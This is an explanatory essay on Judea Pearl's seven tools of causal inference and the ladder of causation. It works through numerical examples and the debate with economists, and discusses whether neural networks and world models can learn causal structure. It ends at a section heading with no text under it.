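# Judea Pearl's seven tools of causal inference and the limits of machine learning

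## What does Pearl's article claim, and what is the ladder of causation?

Causal inference is the study of how to work out what causes what, and how strongly, from data combined with assumptions about where the data came from. It differs from prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down will not cause one, and a table of readings and storms would look the same whether or not it did. The computer scientist Judea Pearl applies this distinction to artificial intelligence in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (*Communications of the ACM*, March 2019). He argues that systems that only fit data can find what goes with what, but not what an action would do or what would have happened otherwise. He also argues that seven tasks these systems cannot do become solvable once someone supplies a causal model.

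Pearl became known in the 1980s for Bayesian networks, graphs that let a computer reason from uncertain evidence (a fever, a recent trip to Africa) to a likely explanation (malaria) with a manageable amount of computation. He won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, largely for that work. In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said he left the field as soon as those tools existed to work on the harder problem of cause and effect.

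The article starts from three obstacles that, in Pearl's view, machine learning had run into. The first is poor adaptability, meaning that systems cope badly with circumstances for which they were not programmed or trained. The second is that they cannot explain their predictions, which erodes users' trust and makes faults hard to diagnose. The third is that they lack an understanding of cause and effect, which Pearl considers necessary, though not sufficient, for human-level intelligence. His remedy for all three is causal models, in particular causal diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. A machine with such a model could answer "What if?" questions by hypothetically altering its representation of the world, and he argues that a machine without one cannot even express them.

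### From workshop talk to article

The article began as a talk at a workshop on causality and machine learning in Long Beach in December 2017. Pearl (2017), in *NIPS 2017*, responded to questions from the audience by sharing his slides and an accompanying paper. The version of the paper from a month later, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), was much more combative than the final article. In it, Pearl presented seven "pillars" instead of tools and concluded that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines", his term for machines that optimise some property of the data without a model of what produced the data. He closed with an example from ancient astronomy. The Babylonians predicted the sky better than the Greeks did, but the Greeks, who had fanciful models of fire-filled tubes, went on to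 measure the Earth.

The argument centres on a three-level ranking of causal questions, which Shpitser and Pearl (2008) had already laid out in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*.

A later change in wording considerably narrows one of Pearl's claims. In January 2018 he wrote that the hierarchy explains why statistics-based systems cannot reason about "actions, experiments and explanations". A reader's blog summary from that September, which uses the paper's new title, *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2018), still quotes "actions", but the November manuscript and the printed article have "(novel) actions". The added word matters because a system with data on how thousands of customers reacted to randomly assigned discounts can predict the effect of the next such discount, but not the effect of something nobody has tried. The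 January introduction had already mentioned "interventions not encountered before", so the change probably brings the summary sentence into line with what Pearl meant all along.

Another change went the opposite way. In November Pearl "postulated" that all three obstacles require causal modelling tools. In March he wrote "I show" that such tools can overcome them, so a hypothesis that the tools are necessary became a stated result that they are sufficient. The article contains no experiment on a learning system, so his claim rests on the mathematics of the tools and their record in epidemiology and the social sciences.

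### The three levels

The ladder of causation, or causal hierarchy, ranks questions by what one must know to answer them. A question at any level calls for information from that level or a higher one. (The printed text has "level j (j > i)", which would leave the top level with no answerable questions at all. It is a slip. The caption to the article's own figure has "level i or higher", and the November manuscript has the right sign.)

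The lowest level, **association**, concerns how seeing X changes what we should expect of Y. Its notation is P(y|x), the probability that Y = y given that we observed X = x. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can compute how much more likely from its receipts without knowing why. Pearl calls answering such questions the hallmark of current machine learning.

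The next rung, **intervention**, concerns what happens to Y if we set X to a value ourselves. This is written P(y|do(x)), where do(x) means that we fix X at x regardless of what would otherwise determine it. Pearl's example is a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Old sales data may well include days when the price was twice as high, and the blog summary objected that a predictive model trained on those days might be enough. Pearl answers that it would, but only if the shop reproduced the market conditions of that time. Suppose the price last doubled during a shortage, when people were willing to pay much more. The data then mix the effect of the price with the effect of the shortage, and the shop wants to know only the effect of the price.

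**Counterfactuals** are at the top of the ladder. They concern what Y would have been in a particular case had X been different, given what did happen. For example, Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary. What would he earn had he finished? Pearl writes such questions as P(y_x|x′,y′), the probability that Y would be y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. The part after the bar distinguishes this level from the others. Joe's actual salary carries information about his talents and luck, which an average over everyone who finished college ignores. The answer has to use that information while changing his schooling.

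Questions on the upper two levels can sound alike, as two of the article's aspirin examples show. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is about an intervention, and a randomised trial can answer it for people in general. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual, and no trial can settle it directly because nobody can repeat the same evening without the pill. Civil courts ask counterfactual questions when they decide whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act.

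Knowledge at a higher level of the ladder can answer questions at the levels below it. Someone who can work out what would have happened if the price had been doubled can also predict what will happen if it is doubled, and someone who can predict the effects of interventions can also predict associations when no one intervenes. Pearl holds that data from a lower level cannot answer questions at a higher one, however large the dataset.

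### "Just curve fitting"

This ranking underlies Pearl's best-known provocation, his remark to Quanta Magazine that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". When the interviewer suggested that he was not very impressed with machine learning, Pearl replied that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. His concern was with the next steps, such as building a robot scientist that plans its own experiments.

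Pearl argues that a system stays on the first level, whatever its objective function, as long as it optimises some property of the observed data, "however noble or sophisticated", and makes no reference to the world outside the data. He was responding to an audience member in Long Beach who objected that deep learning does more than fit curves, since its practitioners work hard to avoid overfitting, the error of learning quirks of one sample that will not recur in the next. Pearl included this response in the main text of the January paper and moved it to a footnote in the article.

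The second condition matters most, because a system that refers to nothing outside its observations is almost by definition confined to the level of observations, as the blog summary pointed out. Its writer also suggested that reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the results, already operates on the second level. Pearl accepts that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by acting, and that children do so by playing with things. So the footnote leaves open which systems meet its condition.

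### Structural causal models

To compute anything above the first level, Pearl uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable is produced by its causes and by unobserved factors. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which a model has four parts: the unobserved factors U, the observed variables V, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over U. Intervening on X means replacing the function that normally produces X with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged.

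A small model of a clinic from the same paper illustrates all three levels. Let U be a patient's age, scaled so that patients are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth (U of 0.8 or more) and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4. Treatment 1 is slightly worse and lowers that threshold to, say, 0.3.

- *Seeing.* Nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because only the old receive it. On treatment 1 the recovery rate is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Treatment 1 looks far better.
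- *Doing.* Give everyone treatment 0 and 0.4 of them recover. Give everyone treatment 1 and 0.3 do. The ranking flips.
- *Imagining.* Take a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover. Her U must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. Treatment 0 would have cured her if it lies below 0.4, so the chance that she would have recovered on the other treatment is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

Calculating the last figure requires the equations themselves, because we have to apply what we learned about this patient to a hypothetical case in which she got a different treatment.

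### The inference engine and a worked example

In practice, analysts don't know the equations, but they often have a rough idea of which variables affect which. Pearl describes an "inference engine" that can work from that idea instead. Its inputs are assumptions in the form of a causal diagram, a query, and data. It produces three outputs. The *estimand* is a formula that expresses the causal question in terms of quantities that can be estimated from data. The *estimate* is the number obtained by applying the formula to the data, along with a statement of its uncertainty. The *fit indices* measure how well the data agree with the assumptions. If no such formula exists, the engine reports failure because the query is not identifiable, meaning that it cannot be answered from the stated assumptions and the available kind of data.

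Pearl's illustration has three variables: whether a patient takes a drug (X), whether the patient recovers (Y), and gender (Z), with arrows from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y. Gender is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. The query is P(Y|do(X)), the effect of the drug on recovery. Pearl gives no figures, so suppose there are 1,000 patients, half of them men, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women take the drug.

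| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 160 (0.40) | 100 | 30 (0.30) |
| Women | 100 | 80 (0.80) | 400 | 280 (0.70) |
| Everyone | 500 | 240 (0.48) | 500 | 310 (0.62) |

Men do better with the drug, and so do women, yet in the bottom row the patients who took it did worse. The reason is who took it. Four in five of the drug-takers are men, and men in this example recover less often whatever they take. Written out, the observed rate weights each gender by its share *among those who made the same choice*:

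P(Y|X) = Σz P(Y|X, z) P(z|X)

With the drug: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.48
Without it: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

If we hand out the drug ourselves, gender no longer influences who gets it. In the diagram, the arrow from Z to X disappears. The treated group then has the same mix of men and women as the whole population, and the weights change accordingly. This is the estimand that the engine derives, known as the adjustment formula:

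P(Y|do(X)) = Σz P(Y|X, z) P(z)

With the drug: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60
Without it: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.50

So the drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points, although the raw comparison has it fourteen points behind.

The example also illustrates the footnote on objective functions. A learner that predicts recovery from drug use alone will converge on 0.48 and 0.62, and guarding against overfitting only reinforces those numbers, because the held-back patients chose their treatment in the same way as the rest. A learner that also receives gender as an input can estimate all four rates within the groups very well. Pearl says deep learning excels at estimating statistical relationships from sparse data, and he uses it for that purpose in the engine. But the instruction to average those rates with the weights P(z) comes from the diagram.

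### The limits Pearl sets

The 2019 article ends with two caveats that were not in the January 2018 version. The first is that the theoretical limits on model-free learning do not apply to prediction, diagnosis and recognition, because what an action would do, or what might have happened, matters less in these tasks. They include much of what people used machine learning for in 2019, such as labelling photographs and reading scans.

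The second is that every causal conclusion depends on the assumed structure being right, and the data may not be enough to check it. The assumptions in a causal diagram are represented by the arrows left out. In the drug example, they are that recovery does not influence drug-taking, that the drug does not influence gender and, most importantly, that nothing besides gender affects both drug-taking and recovery. The fit index is empty in this example because an arrow joins every pair of variables, so the diagram predicts no pattern that the data could contradict. Pearl warns that if the true structure differs from the assumed one and the data fit both equally well, "substantial errors may result". A sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the answer under other assumptions, can sometimes gauge the size of these errors.

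Changing the labels in the table is enough to produce such an error. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but Z is now high or low blood pressure measured after treatment, with "high" in the men's row, and nothing else affects both drug-taking and recovery. The arrow now runs from the drug to Z, and the drug affects patients partly by raising their blood pressure. Averaging over Z with fixed weights would leave out the harm this causes. The raw comparison, 0.48 against 0.62, is now the right one, and it shows that the drug is harmful, although it helped under the first diagram.

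## What does each of the seven tools do?

The drug table supported opposite conclusions under two diagrams, so it is important to get the diagram right. Pearl's first tool helps an analyst state a diagram and find which parts of it the data could contradict. The next five tools use a diagram, and the last searches for diagrams that fit the data.

### 1. Encoding assumptions

Drawing the arrows makes assumptions visible. Pearl makes them testable with *d-separation* (the "d" is for "directional"), a rule for predicting from the pattern of arrows which variables should be statistically independent.

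In the causal chain fire → smoke → alarm, with no other arrows, fires and alarms are correlated. But among moments with the same amount of smoke, knowing whether there is a fire doesn't help us predict the alarm. Holding the middle variable fixed, or "conditioning on" it, blocks the path.

Conditioning on a collider, a common effect of two causes, instead opens a path that was closed. Suppose half of all cars have a bad battery, half have a bad fuel pump, the two faults are unrelated, and either one stops the engine and nothing else does. Among stopped cars, two thirds have a bad battery. If a mechanic then finds that the pump is fine, the battery must be bad. The faults are therefore dependent among stopped cars, even though they are independent among cars in general.

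The economist Guido Imbens, who has both explained and criticized these methods, gives the general rule for when a path between two variables is blocked in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019). A path is blocked if we condition on a non-collider along it, or if it contains a collider and we condition on neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. If every path between two variables is blocked, they should be independent given whatever we conditioned on.

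If the diagram fire → smoke → alarm is right, a linear regression of the alarm on both smoke and fire should give fire a coefficient of zero. If the coefficient clearly isn't zero, the diagram is wrong. We learn less from a zero coefficient, because the reversed chain alarm → smoke → fire implies the same result.

### 2. Controlling for confounding

The same rule settles which variables to adjust for. A backdoor path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow *into* X, and it can carry an association that has nothing to do with X's effect. The *backdoor criterion* says that the adjustment formula from the drug example works for any set of variables that blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing that X affects. (Blood pressure measured after treatment fails the second condition.)

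Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias. In the pattern X ← A → Z ← B → Y, the collider Z blocks the backdoor path between X and Y. Adjusting for Z opens that path and biases the estimate of X's effect on Y.

The criterion also requires measuring the right variables. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) points out that in many practical applications the measured variables are only proxies for the real causes, so they won't block any backdoor path. For instance, a postcode is a poor proxy for a family's wealth.

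If adjustment is impossible, *do-calculus* may still find an answer. It consists of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(x). Roughly, they let us

- drop an observation that d-separation shows to be irrelevant;
- replace doing x with seeing x, when the variables we condition on block every backdoor path;
- drop do(x) altogether, when no chain of forward arrows leads from X to Y.

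If we can rewrite the expression until no "do" is left, we have an estimand. The rules are also complete, meaning that if they cannot remove the "do", no other method can compute the effect from observational data and that diagram alone. The simplest diagram where this happens has an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of both.

The *front-door* case shows what the calculus adds. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. The gene is unmeasured, so we can't adjust for it. Suppose also that half the population smokes, that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar deposits, and that cancer rates, which are invented and unrealistically high, are as follows.

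| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Non-smokers | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The raw cancer rates are 0.29 for smokers and 0.06 for non-smokers, a gap of 23 points. To find the causal part, we go through the tar in two steps. Nothing confounds smoking and tar, so smoking really does raise the chance of tar from 0.1 to 0.9. Tar and cancer do have a backdoor path, through smoking and the gene, but adjusting for smoking blocks it. Averaging each column over smokers and non-smokers gives a cancer rate of 0.225 with tar and 0.125 without. Then we combine the steps:

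P(Y|do(x)) = Σz P(z|x) Σx′ P(Y|z, x′) P(x′)

Everyone smokes: 0.9 × 0.225 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.215
Nobody smokes: 0.1 × 0.225 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.135

Smoking accounts for 8 points of the gap and the gene for the other 15, although nobody measured the gene. This calculation works only if the gene has no effect on tar, smoking affects cancer only through tar, and nothing else affects both tar and cancer.

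### 3. Computing counterfactuals

As in the clinic example, answering questions about a particular person requires the equations. Suppose salary, in thousands of dollars, is 20 + 5 × years of college + U, where U stands for everything else about a person. Joe has two years of college and earns 35. What would he earn with a third year?

1. *Infer the unobserved factors.* 35 = 20 + 10 + U, so Joe's U is 5.
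2. *Change the cause.* Set his years of college to 3 and leave everything else alone, including U.
3. *Recompute.* 20 + 15 + 5 = 40.

If U averages zero, people with three years of college earn 35 on average, which is what Joe earns already. Judging by that average, a third year would seem to add nothing to his earnings.

The answer is only as good as the equation. Suppose instead that people differ in how much they gain from college, so that salary is 20 + (5 + V) × years. Joe's V is then 2.5, and a third year would bring him to 42.5. If U and V both average zero whatever people's schooling, the two equations imply the same average salary at every level of schooling, so an experiment that reported only averages could not choose between them. (The spread of salaries might, since it grows with schooling under the second equation.)

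Imbens notes that most third-level questions depend on how a person's outcomes with and without the treatment are related. The data do not show this relationship, so they can only narrow the answers to a range. Pearl's algorithms can determine whether a given counterfactual can be estimated from the available data and the diagram, and often it cannot.

### 4. Separating direct from indirect effects

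Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Imbens gives the example of genetic variants on chromosome 15 that are associated with lung cancer. The variants might cause cancer directly, or they might cause it by making people smoke.

The arithmetic is easy in a linear model such as M = 2X and Y = 3X + 4M. Raising X by one adds 3 to Y directly. It also raises M by 2, which adds another 8 to Y. The total effect is 11, and about 73% of it passes through M.

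When X and M interact, the direct and indirect effects no longer add up to the total. If Y = 3X + 4M + XM, raising X from 0 to 1 raises M from 0 to 2 and Y by 13. Changing X while holding M at 0 raises Y by 3, the direct effect. Leaving X at 0 while M rises to 2 raises Y by 8, the indirect effect. The remaining 2 points appear only when both change. In the linear case, subtracting the indirect effect from the total gives the direct effect, but here it gives 5, which is the effect of X when M is already at 2.

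So we have to say which direct effect we mean. The usual definition is a counterfactual one, namely how the outcome would change if X changed but M kept the value it would have had, had X stayed the same. In the gene example, we imagine a person who carries the variant but smokes as much as they would have without it.

Even if X is randomised, an unmeasured factor that affects both M and Y still confounds the effect of M on Y. For example, a stressful job might lead people to smoke and also expose them to fumes.

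### 5. Carrying results to a new population

Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.20 in young patients and by 0.05 in old ones. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average effect would be 0.125. In a town where 80% of patients are old, we should expect an average effect of 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08.

This reweighting assumes that the effect within each age group is the same in both places. If old people in the town also take a blood thinner that interferes with the treatment, 0.08 is wrong. To check the assumption, Pearl and his former student Elias Bareinboim add a marker to the diagram for each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations, pointing at that variable. Reweighting by age is valid if, once we assign the treatment ourselves, age blocks every path from the markers to the outcome. This condition holds if the only marker points at age,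 but not if one points at recovery.

Pearl offers this tool as a remedy for machine learning systems that adapt poorly. He argues that associations alone cannot identify which mechanism has changed. A hospital that sees a drug's average benefit fall from 0.125 to 0.08 might have older patients, or it might have received a weak batch. Reweighting by age helps only in the first case.

### 6. Recovering from missing data

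How to repair missing data depends on why they are missing, which is a causal question. In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Mohan and Pearl (2018) add a variable R to the diagram for each incomplete measurement. R records whether the value is missing, and they draw arrows into it from whatever causes the gaps.

One example of missing data is a school survey of age, gender and obesity in which older teenagers are reluctant to report their weight. Age causes the missing answers, and the school knows everyone's age. Suppose all 100 younger pupils answer, and 10 of them are obese. Only 50 of the 100 older pupils answer, and 15 of those are obese. Discarding the incomplete records gives an obesity rate of 25/150, or 17%. But among pupils of the same age, obesity is equally common in those who answer and those who don't. Weighting the rates within the age groups, 10% and 30%, by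 the true group sizes therefore gives the correct figure of 20%.

Suppose a survey asks only about income, and the very rich and the very poor tend not to answer. Because income itself affects who answers, no method can recover the true distribution, however large the sample. Data on another variable can sometimes make recovery possible. Suppose we know that 44% of all candidates for a job are experienced, and that among those who report their income, 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners are experienced. If experience influences reporting only through income, those two percentages also hold for candidates who don't report their income. The share h of high earners among all candidates must then satisfy 0.8h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.44, so h is 0.4.

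Pearl's 2019 article understates what existing methods for missing data can handle. Pearl writes that the existing literature is limited to data missing "at random", which he explains as "independent of values taken by other variables in the model". Statisticians call this missing *completely* at random. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, quote the statistician Donald Rubin's original 1976 definition of "missing at random", which is wider. It requires that, given the observed values, the probability of the actual pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. The gaps may depend on the observed values in any way.

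The school survey therefore already counts as missing at random, and standard software can handle it. Mohan and Pearl draw the distinction correctly, so this looks like a slip in the shorter article. Their diagrams add a way to see which category a problem falls into, and solutions for some problems outside Rubin's condition, like the job candidates problem.

### 7. Causal discovery

Can a machine find the diagram itself? The d-separation rule suggests a method: test which variables are independent given which others, and keep the diagrams that imply that pattern. (Gaps in the data can create spurious associations and mislead such a search. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) uses Mohan and Pearl's diagrams to extend the guarantees for complete data to incomplete data.)

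Usually several diagrams fit the data. With two correlated variables, X → Y and Y → X fit equally well. With three variables, the chain, the reversed chain and the common cause all imply the same independence, while the collider implies a different one. Sometimes all the diagrams that fit give the same answer to the analyst's question. When their answers differ, the analyst needs further assumptions.

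One way to tell cause from effect is to assume that effects are linear and that the noise does not follow a bell curve. Let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + N, where the noise N is also +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever X is. If we instead try to predict X from Y, the best line is X = Y/2. Its error is zero when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. Because the errors depend on Y, we can conclude under these assumptions that X causes Y and not the reverse. If X and N both followed bell curves, the errors would not depend on Y, and the method could not tell the two directions apart.

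Another way to infer causal direction is to wait for something to change. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Discovery from Changes*, use local, spontaneous changes in the environment, which the 2019 article calls "shocks". Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and traffic jams form on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. In the wet season, it rains on half of all days. The chance of a jam given rain remains 80%, but the chance of rain given a jam rises from 50% to 80%, and the overall frequency of jams rises from 32% to 50%. These shifts require only one mechanism to change if rain causes jams, but two at once if jams cause rain. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) proves that the direction between two associated variables is identifiable if only one mechanism changes. If both change, this comparison no longer indicates the direction.

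### The economists' objection

Causal discovery rarely produces a single diagram, so somebody usually has to draw one before using the other tools. Imbens, who shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for work on causal inference, thinks drawing the diagram is much harder than working out what follows from it.

The difficulty is justifying the arrows that a diagram leaves out. In 1995 Pearl published a diagram of the effect of soil fumigation on crops, with eelworms and birds among its variables. Imbens adds two arrows, because birds might eat the seeds and fumigation might affect the birds' other food. Both effects are plausible, and the original diagram assumes that neither exists. Imbens observes that anyone can think of a reason to add an arrow, but it is very difficult to convince a seminar of economists that an arrow does *not* belong.

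Imbens finds the front-door example no better. The statistician David Freedman had objected that the smoking gene might also affect tar, that smoking might cause cancer in other ways, and that nobody can accurately measure tar in living people. Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, Pearl declined to defend the diagram, saying he was not a cancer specialist. Imbens replies that Freedman wasn't one either. He doubts that many credible examples exist if the method's advocates won't defend their favourite one.

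Pearl replies that economists make the same assumptions in a form that nobody can judge. Many of them work with *potential outcomes*, where Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. To justify adjusting for Z, they assume that treatment is independent of the pair Y(0), Y(1) given Z. In *Comments on Nick Huntington-Klein's review "Pearl before economists"*, Pearl (2023) lists four such formulas and asks readers to say which hold in any situation they know well. He thinks nobody can do this. With a diagram, the analyst only has to ask whether something else influences both treatment and outcome.

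Pearl and Imbens had already argued about this in 2014, in the comments under *Are economists smarter than epidemiologists?*, a post on Pearl's blog signed "eb". Imbens said he found potential outcomes more helpful for judging whether an assumption was plausible, and that persuasive real-world examples would do more to convert economists than attacks on their integrity. Pearl apologised for the tone and said that it is exponentially hard to check whether one independence follows from a list of others, but quick to read it off a graph.

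Pearl seems to be right about visibility. An adjustment that assumes there is no hidden confounder depends on that assumption whether or not anyone draws the diagram. Loftus (2024), in *Position*, makes a similar case about predictive models, whose users often leave readers to draw the causal conclusion. He cites a review of 1,170 articles in health journals. Few of the articles explicitly set out to estimate a causal effect, but about 60% of the discussion sections recommended some action.

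But making an assumption visible doesn't make it true. Some research designs can help make it true. If a lottery decides who is drafted into the army, we know that no hidden factor influenced the draw. Economists can use the draw as an "instrument", something that affects the outcome only by affecting the treatment. The front-door method has no counterpart to the lottery, because no design guarantees that tar and cancer lack a hidden common cause.

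Instruments also expose a limit of the diagrams. The arrows alone do not identify the average effect of military service on earnings. If we add the assumption that being drafted never makes anyone less likely to serve, we can compute the average effect for those who served because they were drafted. Imbens considers this a result that diagrams cannot deliver. Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, responds that a structural model can include this kind of assumption, written with exactly the same formula. That is true, but the formula is then needed to express the assumption because the arrows can't.

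Pearl conceded that there was "much truth" in the complaint that the diagram literature had few substantive examples in economics, but he blamed economists for rejecting the tools. Epidemiologists had widely adopted them. *Pearl before economists* (Huntington-Klein, 2022) found that structural causal models were still highly popular outside economics and little used within it.

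## Is it true that fitting data cannot answer causal questions?

Pearl and the economists disagree about how to write down causal assumptions, but both think an analyst has to make some. Machine learning researchers had a reason to hope that a neural network with enough data might learn the right causal model without such assumptions. A large enough network can approximate any function, and a structural causal model is largely a set of functions.

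Fitting data cannot answer causal questions if the data come from passive observation and the network has no other information. An example with a few coin flips shows why.

### Why the levels come apart

Suppose we have a long list of pairs (X, Y) in which both values are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. The list would look the same whether X is a fair coin flip and Y copies it, or Y is the flip and X copies it. Now suppose we set X to 1 ourselves. If Y copies X, Y is 1 with probability 1, but if X copies Y, we have only overwritten the copy, and Y is 1 with probability 1/2.

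We can still tell from the list that the probability we want is between 1/2 and 1. In half the cases, X and Y were both already 1, so setting X to 1 would change nothing. In the other half, X was 0, and nobody saw what Y would have been if X had been 1. The two coin models give the two ends of that range, and a longer list would not narrow it.

A lack of correlation doesn't show that a treatment has no effect, either. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which treatment and survival are unrelated in the data, although treating everyone would help. The example works as if each patient flipped two coins. Patients whose first coin is heads survive regardless of treatment. Those who get tails and then heads survive only if treated, and those who get two tails die regardless. Patients are treated only when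 their two coins match, so those whom the treatment would save never get it. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated survive, but three quarters would survive if everyone were treated.

An experiment would settle both of these cases, but some questions remain open even after every possible experiment. Let X and U be independent fair coins, with U unobserved. Either Y equals U, or Y equals X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

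| | Y = U, X set to 0 | Y = U, X set to 1 | Y = X xor U, X set to 0 | Y = X xor U, X set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column contains one 0 and one 1, so Y is 1 half the time under either model, whatever we do to X. But the models differ on what Y would have been had X been 0 in a single case where X and Y were both 1. If Y = U, then U must be 1, so Y would still have been 1. If Y = X xor U, then U must be 0, so Y would have been 0.

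A drug that does nothing and a drug that saves half of all patients and kills the other half could produce identical trial results, with 50% survival in both the treated and control groups. The difference matters to the family of someone who took the drug and died, because only the second drug would have caused the death.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues say that a level of the ladder *collapses* to a lower one, for a given model, if every model that agrees with it on all the lower-level facts also agrees on all the higher-level ones. If intervention collapsed to association, correlations would determine the effect of every action. They prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that the levels almost never collapse. This gives a formal basis to the rule in Pearl's article that a question at one level can be answered only with information from that level or above.

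"Almost never" here means that if we draw a model at random from all those with the same observed variables, the probability of drawing one with a collapse is zero, under any smooth probability distribution over the models. A collapse is still possible, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly 1/2, even though the probability of that is also zero.

The coin that Y copies is one of the exceptions. Experiments would show that Y always matches X, so we would know that in any single case Y would have been 0 if X had been 0. The counterfactual level therefore collapses to the level of intervention. The level of intervention never collapses to the level of association. For every model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another that produces the same observations but different effects of interventions. For example, if the variables are correlated, one hidden common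 cause produces the whole pattern in the second model.

More data or faster computers do not remove the limit either, because it comes from what the data contain rather than how hard they are to process.

The theorem shows that lower-level data cannot answer some higher-level questions, but it does not rule out answering others. It also gives little indication of how often collapse occurs in the systems people care about, because those systems are not a random sample. Engineers, for example, build light switches to behave like the copying coin. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result, because much of their field consists of finding modest assumptions under which lower-level data can answer higher-level questions. The methods of causal discovery are one example.

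### A network that can represent everything

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee, Bengio and Bareinboim, 2021) shows that the theorem also applies to neural networks, whatever their architecture.

"The Causal-Neural Connection" defines a *neural causal model* as a structural causal model in which every function is a neural network and the unobserved factors are random numbers between 0 and 1. It proves that for any structural causal model, some neural causal model matches it on all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, so the network could always learn the right answer. It also proves that fitting the observations is almost never enough to identify that answer, because other versions of the network fit equally well and predict different effects. A network trained on the copied coins could fit the data perfectly with either Y copying X or X copying Y.

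Xia and colleagues address this by building a causal diagram into the network's connections. If we allow only networks in which X influences Y and the two share no hidden cause, every network that fits the copied coins predicts that setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1. If we reverse the arrow, every network that fits predicts that Y will equal 1 with probability 1/2. In general, a question is identifiable if all the networks that match the diagram and fit the data give the same answer. Their algorithm checks whether a question is identifiable and, if so, estimates the effect.

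Neural networks can do causal inference, given the same kind of assumptions that Pearl's own tools need. Xia and colleagues point out that *The Book of Why* attached a similar condition to the claim about deep learning. The book says that such systems cannot answer questions about interventions if they learn only from first-level observations and lack a causal model. Deep learning researchers have argued for addressing this limit both by getting better data and by building in assumptions.

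### Learning by acting

A learner that can set X itself can solve the puzzle of the copied coins by setting X to 1 ten times and watching Y. If X is only a copy of Y, the chance that Y comes up 1 all ten times is 1 in 1,024.

Pearl's article accepts that children and planning programs can learn the effects of actions by trying them. It adds that children usually do this "in a deterministic playground", where experiments can also settle counterfactuals.

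Yann LeCun centres his research on this kind of learning. In a conversation with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes a "world model" that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. He calls this a causal model. His example is an eight-month-old in a highchair who throws toy after toy on the floor, checking that gravity applies to everything. A helium balloon fascinates the child because it does not fall.

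LeCun is right that a model of this kind can answer questions about interventions, but only if the actions in its training data were really interventions. Suppose we train a world model on the records of the clinic described earlier, where doctors chose treatments by age, but leave out the patients' ages. The model will reproduce the misleading recovery rates in the records, so a planner that used it would pick the worse treatment. The infant largely avoids this problem because its choice of toy has little to do with whether the toy will fall.

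LeCun also says that models learned from observation alone can be "kind of causal", citing astronomy, where nobody can intervene on a planet. Once astronomers put the Sun at the centre, the orbits became much simpler to predict. But predicting where the planets will be next year is still on the first level of Pearl's hierarchy. To work out what would happen if one of them disappeared, we need a theory of what pulls on what, which astronomers developed by adding assumptions about mechanisms.

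Acting also has limits. A learner cannot discover whether Y equals U or X xor U, however many times it sets X. Some experiments are also too expensive or harmful to run. JPT's *An AI Pioneer Wants His Algorithms To Understand the "Why"*, a 2019 article about Bengio, gives the example of a robot that understands that dropping things breaks them, so it doesn't need to toss dozens of vases on the floor. Bengio adds that people can drive prudently without living through many accidents, because they can imagine them. A learner with only a record of its own past actions cannot do that. It needs a way to infer the effects of actions it hasn't tried from those it has.

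### Learning from change

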